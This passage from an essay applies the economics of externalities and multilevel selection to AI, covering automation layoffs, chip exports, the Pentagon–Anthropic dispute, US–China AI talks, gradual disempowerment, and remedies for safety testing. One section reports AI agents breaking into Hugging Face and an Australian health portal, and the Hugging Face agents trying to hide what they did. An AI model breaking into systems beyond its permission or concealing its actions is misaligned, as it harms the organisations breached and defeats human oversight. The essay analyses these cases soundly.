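- k measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm extends it to more tasks.

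The firms share the industry's revenue equally, so each bears only ℓ/N of the loss it causes. The share of tasks that each firm automates, and the share that would maximise their joint profit, are

each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N)/k

best joint choice = (s − ℓ)/k

One of the paper's illustrations has seven firms, a wage of 1, s = 0.7, ℓ = 0.35 and k = 1. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although their combined profit would be highest if each automated 35%. Automation raises each firm's profit by 1.6% of its original wage bill, but would raise it by 6.1% if all automated 35%. Workers' income falls by about 45%, compared with about 25% at the lower level of automation.

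A firm that automates less than 65% lowers its own profit whatever its rivals do, so restraint is strongly altruistic. Since all the firms automate equally, none gains market share, and the damage is entirely transmission change. The damage grows with the number of competitors. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of demand.

The conflict depends on displaced workers losing income. If they recovered all of it, the two formulas would give the same answer, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The effect of lowering k, which makes automation easier, depends on whether automating a task saves a firm more than the industry loses in spending. In the example it does, so if k fell to 0.35, both formulas would give full automation. The firms would then have no conflict with one another, although every employee in the industry would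 have lost their job. If s were only 0.3, which is less than ℓ, the firms would earn the most together by automating nothing. Lowering k would then worsen the conflict, and once k reached 0.25, every firm would automate everything, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to compare remedies. With the same seven firms, their formulas give these results:

| Policy | Share each firm automates | Best joint share |
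|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income, or a tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 65% of their lost pay instead of 30% | 68% | 53% |
| Firms pay out all their profits to workers | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to maximise their joint profit | 50% for the four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

Only the tax closes the gap, because it charges each firm for the loss it imposes on the other six. A basic income helps displaced workers but doesn't change how much a firm saves by automating each task. An agreement among firms would have to include all seven, and each would gain by breaking it. A country that taxed automation alone might drive it abroad, which would repeat the problem between countries.

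Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more productive AI widens the gap, because each firm expands to take sales from rivals that are expanding just as fast. They acknowledge that their model understates the benefit of cheaper goods because it measures money rather than what money buys.

An earlier essay, Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), objects more broadly to this kind of reasoning. It responds to a scenario by the firm Citrini Research in which layoffs and falling spending reinforce each other until the economy collapses. The essay argues that prices would limit the decline, because people buy more services when they become cheaper. It adds that the income workers lose goes to owners, who spend some and save the rest, and that those savings fund investment such as data centres.

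Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend their model to include spending by owners. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, the seven firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, still far above 35%. But a model of one industry can't show whether spending falls across the whole economy, since money that leaves one industry may go to another.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy in which workers spend everything they earn and owners save much of their income, so automation can cause a slump if the government does nothing. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump. A central bank that keeps employment full by lowering interest rates can turn the slump into a boom, but this is difficult because automation raises inflation at first, and weak spending by workers may later require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore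 also recommend employment subsidies or labour tax cuts.

The subsidy is similar to the automation tax, because paying a firm 0.30 for each task it leaves to an employee reduces its saving from automation as much as charging it 0.30 for each task it automates. The papers disagree more about how far a country can offset the lost demand by other means.

### What has happened to employment

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses in these records up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap among young workers had widened steadily since the researchers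 first reported it in August 2025.

A 19% gap could arise without a loss of 19% of jobs. For example, employment might have fallen by 11% in exposed occupations and risen by 10% in the others.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected to the original study as soon as it appeared, even though the researchers had allowed for other economic shocks. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That start date weakens the case that AI was the cause, since ChatGPT came out only on November 30 of that year. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could explain some of the early decline, but they less obviously explain a gap that was still widening in 2026.

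Other studies have found little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish employment records and found almost no change in earnings or hours. Its data end before agents could do long tasks unsupervised, so it is weak evidence about 2026. It also mostly covers people who already had jobs, so it would not show whether employers had stopped hiring beginners.

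None of this confirms the layoff trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign of it would be falling profits across an industry that is laying off many workers. They write that displacement has not reached the necessary scale, and that they have identified a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis under way.

### Selling chips to a rival state

A company's exports can also conflict with its country's security. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, because the chips could help China's armed forces and its AI developers. Each restriction costs Nvidia, the leading seller, revenue. When the government began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

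The government then loosened its policy. In August 2025 it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review and limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers. A licence did not guarantee a sale, because Chinese regulators had been discouraging companies from buying American chips. Nvidia told investors in February that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China.

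Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling chips to China serves American interests as well as his company's. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for its software, which makes it hard for them to switch to another company's chips. If they can't buy from Nvidia, he says, they will buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its own chips and sell them to other countries.

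But Chinese developers who depend on American chips also gain computing power from them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The computing power helps Chinese developers immediately, while the influence is valuable only if China stays dependent, and its government is spending heavily to avoid that. Huang's argument is therefore stronger for chips that China could soon make itself than for chips it is far from being able to make.

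The government's 25% share does little to resolve the conflict. A tax that corrects an externality has to match the harm, as in the seven-firm example, but 25% of a chip's price is unrelated to its military value. If a chip costs 30 to make and sells for 100, the seller still earns 45 after paying the government, so it will sell almost as eagerly as before. The payment also gives the state a financial reason to approve sales that its security agencies oppose.

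### Harm to organisations outside the industry

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victims may have had no dealings with the agent's developer. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two cases from 2026. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

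The victim of such a breach bears the first costs, because it has to find out what the intruder reached, secure its systems and answer to the people whose data it holds. VOA gives no figure for these costs and mentions no payment by OpenAI. OpenAI lost time and computing power when it later paused training, but this did not compensate the organisations its agents had entered.

A developer that doesn't expect to pay for such harm will take too few precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and removes a 10% chance of a breach that would cost outsiders $50 million. It prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so it is worth buying. A developer that expects to pay only 30% of the damage values the safeguard at $1.5 million and goes without it.

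When agents hide their activity, victims trace fewer breaches to the developer, so it can expect to pay less in damages and has less reason to prevent breaches. If victims trace only half of all breaches, the developer would have to pay twice the damage in each traced case to have the right incentive.

One objection to heavy liability is that it might discourage testing. The Hugging Face breach happened during an exercise, and a developer that skipped such exercises would learn less about its agents before customers used them. This is a good reason not to penalise testing more than release, but a weaker reason to leave victims uncompensated, because a developer that had to pay for harm from either would still want to discover dangerous behaviour early.

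The Australian case also involves a conflict between countries. The United States gains tax revenue and influence from OpenAI's growth, while Australia bore the risk to its health data. Australians can't vote for the legislators who write American AI law, so they have to rely on their own courts, on diplomacy or on OpenAI's concern for its reputation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

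A state can also punish a company for restraint. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department began in negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said it would not let private vendors dictate its operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

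On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Anthropic's government contract was worth at most about 1% of its annualised revenue at the time, but the order to contractors threatened far more of its business. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports that the company warned it could lose billions.

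Two federal courts have since reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she doubted that officials really feared sabotage because Hegseth had proposed, days before the designation, using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, and because the government had kept discussing sensitive uses of the company's Mythos model. The armed forces also kept using Claude in their bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

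On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a separate statute. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and permitted by contract. It did not doubt the company's good intentions, but ruled that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

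In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

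The Pentagon has a serious argument about democracy, which is that voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but can't remove Anthropic's executives. A commander also needs to know that a system will work when ordered to. Anthropic answers that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. If so, the limit on autonomous weapons protects soldiers and civilians on all sides, including people who can't vote in American elections.

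The two limits also protect different people. Autonomous weapons would mostly endanger people abroad, so here selection at the national level may have penalised a trait that helps the world. Mass surveillance would mostly affect Americans, so that part of the dispute sets a government department against the country's own citizens rather than the country against the world.

Choosing a more compliant supplier would have been ordinary selection between developers, confined to the military market. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's sales to other businesses. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. If other developers now drop similar limits to avoid the same treatment, the trait will become rarer through transmission change, even though Anthropic has kept growing.

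### Talks between the United States and China

No higher government can make the United States or China take into account the harm it does to the rest of the world, so restraint between them depends on agreement. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They also planned another exchange by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

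In a speech reported on November 11 by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had established the dialogue with China and that the warning channel was still under construction. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The article does not mention whether the November meeting had taken place.

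Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a warning channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on what is serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

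Neither government has agreed to slow down or to limit what its companies build. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the game models, knowing more about a rival encourages restraint when each side can respond to what it sees, but can encourage risk-taking when the two are close and have no chance to respond. A channel for reporting accidents without revealing capabilities might avoid encouraging such risks. It would also give each side a reason not to hide accidents, since the other would trust it less if the truth came out.

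### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition among companies and states could reduce people's influence even if no AI system sought power. People get institutions to serve their interests partly by voting, suing and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need human participation to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers who will obey orders.

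If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions that don't depend on people will tend to outcompete those that do. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. People's economic and political losses also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to resist. People might then be unable to reverse the process.

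The layoff model and the Pentagon dispute each illustrate part of this argument. In the model, each firm's owners get exactly the automation they ask for, but all of them end up poorer than they could have been. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons preserves one of the checks that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because soldiers can refuse unlawful orders and replacing them with weapons built to obey would remove that check.

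Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied online that he doubts this would happen if developers learned to make AI systems do what their users intend at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AIs to warn them if they were losing influence and help them prevent it. But firms in the layoff model foresee the damage perfectly and still can't afford to stop, which suggests that good advice isn't always enough. A tax would stop them, so the disagreement is partly about whether people would use their political power before they lost it.

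Selection between countries may also be too weak to force the outcome. If two economies start at the same size and grow at 3% and 6% a year, the slower one still has 36% of their combined output after 20 years. That leaves time to change course, unless the faster country uses its lead to threaten the slower one. Fear of falling behind could have an effect much sooner than the difference in growth, since a government can abandon a protection in a single vote.

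People can also keep political power without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. However, workers also have a reason to support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's work is needed. Oil states are the nearest comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

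## Whether multilevel selection adds anything to the economics of externalities

An economist could describe most of the conflicts in AI development without mentioning selection. A careful developer supplies a public good, a careless one imposes an externality, and countries that compete for AI companies have the same problem one level up. If economics already explains these conflicts and how to remedy them, the biological framework may add only new terminology.

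### What economics already explains

Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to run a safety test before a release. The test costs $10 million, and a developer that runs it publishes the findings. The findings save each developer $4 million, because all ten use similar methods, and spare the public $30 million of harm. The test is worth $70 million in total, but a developer that runs it loses $6 million.

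Arthur Pigou analysed such gaps between private and social value in 1920 and proposed closing them with taxes and subsidies. Here, a charge of slightly more than $6 million for releasing a model without the test would be enough. In 1960 Ronald Coase replied that the people affected could also bargain. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, those who gained from the test would pay a developer to run it. In practice, the public is too large to negotiate with a developer, and few people know about the risk.

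Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a society should keep adding to a public good until everyone's combined benefit from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. In 1965 Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to supply too little because each member receives only a small share of the benefit. A member with a big enough stake may still pay for everyone. For example, a developer that saved $12 million from the findings would run the test, and its nine rivals would benefit for free.

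Economists have also long described selection among firms. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that even if managers chose at random, the firms whose choices happened to be profitable would survive in the market. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that firms act mostly by routine, and that a routine spreads when the firms that use it grow. Van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009), in *A group selection perspective on economic behavior, institutions and organizations*, stress that a routine belongs to the whole organisation, since no employee, including the boss, knows everything needed to keep the routine running. A developer's procedure for testing and releasing models is a routine in this sense.

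### The Price equation in productivity research

Economists have their own version of the Price equation, the identity that splits a change in an average trait into selection and transmission change. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan use records of individual plants and a five-part formula to explain changes in an industry's average productivity. The table gives the formula in the notation used earlier for AI models, where q and q′ are shares of use at the start and end, z and z′ are safety scores, and z̄ is the starting average. The values come from the earlier example in which developer A replaced its two models with successors that scored 0.1 lower.

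| Part | Formula | What it covers | Value | Place in the Price equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within | ΣqΔz | Units present throughout | −0.050 | Transmission change |
| Between | Σ(q′ − q)(z − z̄) | Units present throughout | +0.025 | Selection |
| Cross | Σ(q′ − q)Δz | Units present throughout | −0.008 | Transmission change |
| Entry | Σq′(z′ − z̄) | New units | 0 | None in the basic version |
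| Exit | −Σq(z − z̄) | Units that closed | 0 | Selection |

The between and exit parts add up to Price's selection term, because a plant that closes counts as a unit with a fitness of zero. The within and cross parts add up to transmission change. The entry part matches the term that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith added to the Price equation for newcomers.

The cross part belongs equally to growth and to changes in the trait, so where to count it is a matter of choice. Okasha's version of the Price equation counts it as selection, which is why it gave +0.017 for selection here instead of +0.025. Foster and colleagues also describe a method that averages starting and ending values, which in effect splits the cross part evenly between selection and transmission change. It would give +0.021 for selection and −0.054 for transmission change.

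The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Between 1977 and 1987, productivity in American manufacturing rose by about 10%, counting all inputs. Shifts in output among surviving plants account for −8% of that growth under the five-part formula and +10% under the averaging method. Net entry, the combined effect of plants opening and closing, accounts for about a quarter under both. Foster, Grim and colleagues later found that reallocation contributed significantly to productivity growth under every approach they tried, although the amount varied. A claim that the market has selected for or against safety among surviving AI developers could also depend on the method.

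Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, calls the five-part formula a slight generalisation of the Price equation, but thinks Price's version handles nested groups better. Economists usually apply the five-part formula to each industry separately and average the results with fairly arbitrary weights. The Price equation can instead be applied again at each level. Using Danish data for 1992 to 2010, Holm found that the usual method understated selection among firms, because labour was moving from manufacturing to services, where output per worker is lower.

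*Population Thinking, Price’s Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* had already recommended Price's method to evolutionary economists and renamed transmission change the innovation effect. Economists were therefore familiar with the basic split between selection and transmission change, but biology had a more consistent way to extend it to several levels.

### The same dispute in biology

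Biologists disagree about whether group selection adds anything to kin selection. In papers from 2007 and 2008, Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner argued that the two are mathematically equivalent and that talk of group selection had mainly caused confusion. Frank shows the equivalence in a simple model where the correlation between members of the same group, which kin selectionists call relatedness, equals the fraction of total variation that lies between groups. Both theories therefore predict the same amount of cooperation.

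Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Krupp (2024) writes in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* that kin selectionists call an act altruistic only if it lowers the actor's lifetime fitness, while supporters of multilevel selection may require only that the actor does worse than others in its group. Kin selectionists can therefore call a weakly altruistic act, which leaves the actor worse off than its group but doesn't lower its lifetime fitness, selfish, while supporters of multilevel selection call it altruistic.

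The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection in his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*. Natural selection explains complex design when things copy themselves over many generations with random errors, and success means leaving more copies. When people apply the idea to tribes or nations, they usually measure success by wealth, size or power, and the innovations are often deliberate. Pinker concluded that group selection then adds little to ordinary history. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about AI companies. The objection is weaker for prompts and models, which developers copy in large numbers.

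Defenders of group selection have answered in several ways. David Sloan Wilson accused critics of an "averaging fallacy", in which they average altruists' fitness across all groups and call the result individual selection, so that group selection disappears by definition. Matthijs van Veelen and Astrid Hopfensitz argued that the equivalence covers only models in which similar individuals end up together. Van den Bergh and Gowdy explain that group selection can also work when groups form at random, if their members share a fate, as in a war that the whole group wins or loses. A kin selectionist could reply that a fighter who helps its group win also helps itself, so the case needs no special theory.

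Okasha asks which description matches the causes. Krupp illustrates the problem with a toy designed by Elliott Sober, in which small grey marbles fall through holes too small for large white ones. The toy separates the colours only because colour happens to go with size. Similarly, customers may have favoured Anthropic for its coding tools rather than its safety. Economists call this confounding, and would look for it even without the theory of group selection.

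### Five possible additions

Gowdy, Dollimore and colleagues (2013) claim in *Economic Cosmology and the Evolutionary Challenge* that theoretical biology has recently advanced faster than economics in understanding cooperation and hierarchy. If so, multilevel selection should explain something about AI development that economics doesn't. There are five plausible candidates.

Traits can spread without anyone intending it, and economics already has this idea in Alchian's account of markets and Hayek's view that customs survive if they help the groups that practise them. In *Human ultrasociality and the invisible hand*, Wilson and Gowdy (2014) argue that self-interest does not reliably serve the common good, and that group-level organisation requires group-level selection. But economists have long limited the invisible hand to markets without externalities. They would also object that a law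 can create order in a group without competition between groups.

**The outcome depends on how variation is divided among groups.** Suppose that the ten developers form two associations of five and share test findings only with fellow members. Five of the ten run the test. Their tests cost $50 million in total and save developers $100 million, however the testers are distributed. The distribution decides who gains:

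| Testers in each association | Average payoff of testers | Average payoff of non-testers | Variation between associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | +$10 million | 0 | 100% |
| 4 and 1 | +$3.6 million | +$6.4 million | 36% |

If growth follows payoff, testing spreads in one case and declines in the other. One test costs 10 and saves an association's members 20, so testing spreads when 20F > 10, or F > 1/2, where F is the fraction of variation that lies between associations.

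A standard calculation of total costs and benefits leaves out this difference, but evolutionary economics includes it. For example, van den Bergh and Gowdy describe a model by the economist Samuel Bowles and colleagues in which sorting and sharing slow the loss of altruists. Economists also have a theory of club goods, which are benefits that only members receive. Dividing developers into associations has no effect when they publish their findings to everyone, because every tester then falls $10 million behind every non-tester, regardless of association.

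Groups can reproduce, and researchers who study spin-offs already trace new companies to their parents and ask what they inherit. The five-part productivity formula treats every new plant as an entrant without a parent, so multilevel selection adds the question of inheritance to that formula, but not to economics as a whole. Van den Bergh and Gowdy contrast new groups formed from a single parent group with new groups whose members come from a common pool. New groups resemble old ones much more closely when they have a single parent, which makes selection between groups more effective. An AI company whose founders come from several laboratories is closer to a group drawn from a common pool.

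**Preferences and rules can change.** Standard models usually take both as given. Van den Bergh and Gowdy warn that policies designed for selfish people can weaken the social norms that restrain selfishness. A developer that tests because its staff consider it a duty might stop if a tax made skipping the test seem like something it could pay for. But the evidence for this effect comes from behavioural economics, and Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources had already shown how communities make and change their own rules.

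Van den Bergh and Gowdy cite an experiment in which people could choose between a community that punished free riders and one that didn't. Most chose the community without punishment at first, but eventually everyone moved to the one with it. Van den Bergh and Gowdy count this as selection among institutions, but an economist could equally say that people learned which community paid better.

Multilevel selection adds more when several rules would each be stable once established. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that competition between groups can then spread the rule that is best for a group without having to overcome selection within it, because nobody gains by breaking the local rule alone. This is relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's race model, where both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable at intermediate hazard. However, leading AI developers compete in a single world market,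 so there is no separate industry with a rule of restraint that could outgrow this one.

**Success can be tracked at each level.** Productivity economists already do this for plants and industries, and Holm's work suggests that they could do it better with the Price equation. That makes this the most practical of the five additions, although it improves the accounting without identifying a new cause.

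### Choosing and being replaced

In *Evolution as a general theoretical framework for economics and public policy*, Wilson and Gowdy (2013) consider the objection that clever people have studied human affairs for so long that evolution would only confirm what they know. They reply that disciplines drift apart when their researchers don't communicate, like species on separate islands. Their main example is that neoclassical economics assumes people maximise their absolute welfare, while natural selection favours those who do better than others.

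The test shows when this matters. Suppose a government charges $8 million for each release without a test. A developer that runs the test loses $6 million overall, which is better than paying the $8 million charge. But a rival that skips the test ends up $2 million ahead of that developer, because it pays $8 million instead of $10 million and benefits equally from the published findings. The charge has made running the test weakly altruistic instead of strongly altruistic.

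If developers calculate their own profits and act on them, all ten will run the test. If they keep fixed policies and the more profitable ones grow faster, testing will become less common. The same payoffs therefore lead to different predictions, and a charge above $10 million would be needed to favour testing in both cases.

The difference is between choice and replacement, which doesn't quite match the division between economics and biology. Nelson and Winter's economic model, in which firms follow routines, could also give the second answer. Economists have studied relative standing at least since Thorstein Veblen wrote about conspicuous consumption in 1899. If a $2 million lead helped a developer win investors, an economist would add that advantage to the payoffs and might also conclude that the developer would skip the test.

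Collins (2013), in *Four reasons why evolutionary theory might not add value to economics*, describes the objections that Wilson and Gowdy answer as variations on one theme. Wilson and Gowdy accept that one can sometimes leave evolution out of a particular question, though not out of a whole field. Leaving it out seems reasonable for a decision as visible as whether to run this test, because AI companies can change a policy within months and $2 million is only 0.004% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, too little to affect its growth noticeably.

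Replacement matters more for traits that nobody chooses or measures. In the experimental market that charged agents for words, accuracy collapsed although no agent decided to be less accurate. An economist would have found the cause by asking which agents would stay solvent, but not by asking what each agent would choose.

### Comparing the remedies

The two approaches can also recommend different amounts of the same remedy. The table shows each remedy applied to the original test, with findings published to all ten developers unless noted.

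| Remedy | When a developer gains by testing | When testers keep up with non-testers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax or liability for untested releases | Expected charge above $6 million | Expected charge above $10 million |
| Legal requirement to test | Expected penalty above $6 million | Expected penalty above $10 million, or a ban on untested releases |
| Agreement, findings published | At least three members, and only if the agreement would end without it | Never |
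| Agreement, findings for members only | At least three members | At least three members |
| Reward for associations in which every member tests | Above $6 million per member, if the others test | Above $10 million per member |

A tax on skipping the test is useful when the government can see whether a developer ran it but doesn't know what it costs each developer. If one developer could run the test for $5 million and another only for $100 million, each would decide whether to run it or pay the tax. Liability makes developers pay for the harm they actually cause, so the government doesn't have to choose a test. But it works poorly when victims can't trace the harm to its source or when the damages exceed what a company can pay. Neither remedy requires group selection, although van den Bergh and Gowdy give a reason to check whether a charge displaces an existing norm.

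If every developer obeys a legal minimum for testing, there is no variation in testing, so selection can't act against testers. An enforced minimum is therefore more robust than a small tax, which may persuade developers to test while still letting non-testers grow faster. But a uniform rule would waste money if some developers' models were too weak to need the test.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both aim to set minimum standards for advanced AI. The New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require the test in this example. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if a law with fines of that size required the test, a developer would save money by skipping it and paying one fine, unless it also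 feared losing customers or facing further legal action.

State laws also create variation between groups. If New York and Illinois set different rules, other states could compare the results and copy the better one. Van den Bergh and Gowdy see this kind of parallel experiment as an advantage of having several groups. The comparison would be weak for AI, because a developer that sells the same model nationwide may follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which would make the results the same in every state.

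If three developers agree to test and publish, each gains $2 million and each of the seven outsiders gains $12 million. The agreement can hold only with exactly three members, because if one left, the other two would lose money by continuing, and a fourth member would do better to leave. Economists have found that voluntary climate treaties also tend to stay small when outsiders share the benefit. Selection makes the agreement harder to sustain, because members fall $10 million behind outsiders each time they test and publish.

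Sharing the findings only with members solves both problems, because outsiders then gain nothing. But with three members, each test saves developers $12 million instead of $40 million, and the public remains exposed to faults in the other seven companies' models. If the developers would have run the tests anyway, keeping the findings private can protect an agreement but leave the world less safe than publishing them would.

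Outside enforcement can help an agreement, but Van den Bergh and Gowdy report that externally imposed rules and monitoring can also destabilise cooperation that a community has built for itself, especially when the monitoring is poor. Most of that evidence comes from fisheries, forests and other local resources. Ten companies that keep secrets from one another and compete for the same customers have much less shared experience to protect, so poor monitoring may be a greater danger to them than outside interference.

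A government could offer contracts or cheap computing power to an association only if every member ran the test. This resembles Muir's method of keeping or rejecting whole cages of hens. Economists would call it a team incentive, and they know its main weakness is that one careless member deprives all the others of the reward. If a developer expects another member to skip the test, it has no reason to run its own.

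The reward would also affect which developers join together. Careful developers would look for careful partners and exclude companies they didn't trust, so more of the variation would be between associations and less within them. Muir had to put his hens in family groups to get this effect, but developers could sort themselves if they could verify one another's tests.
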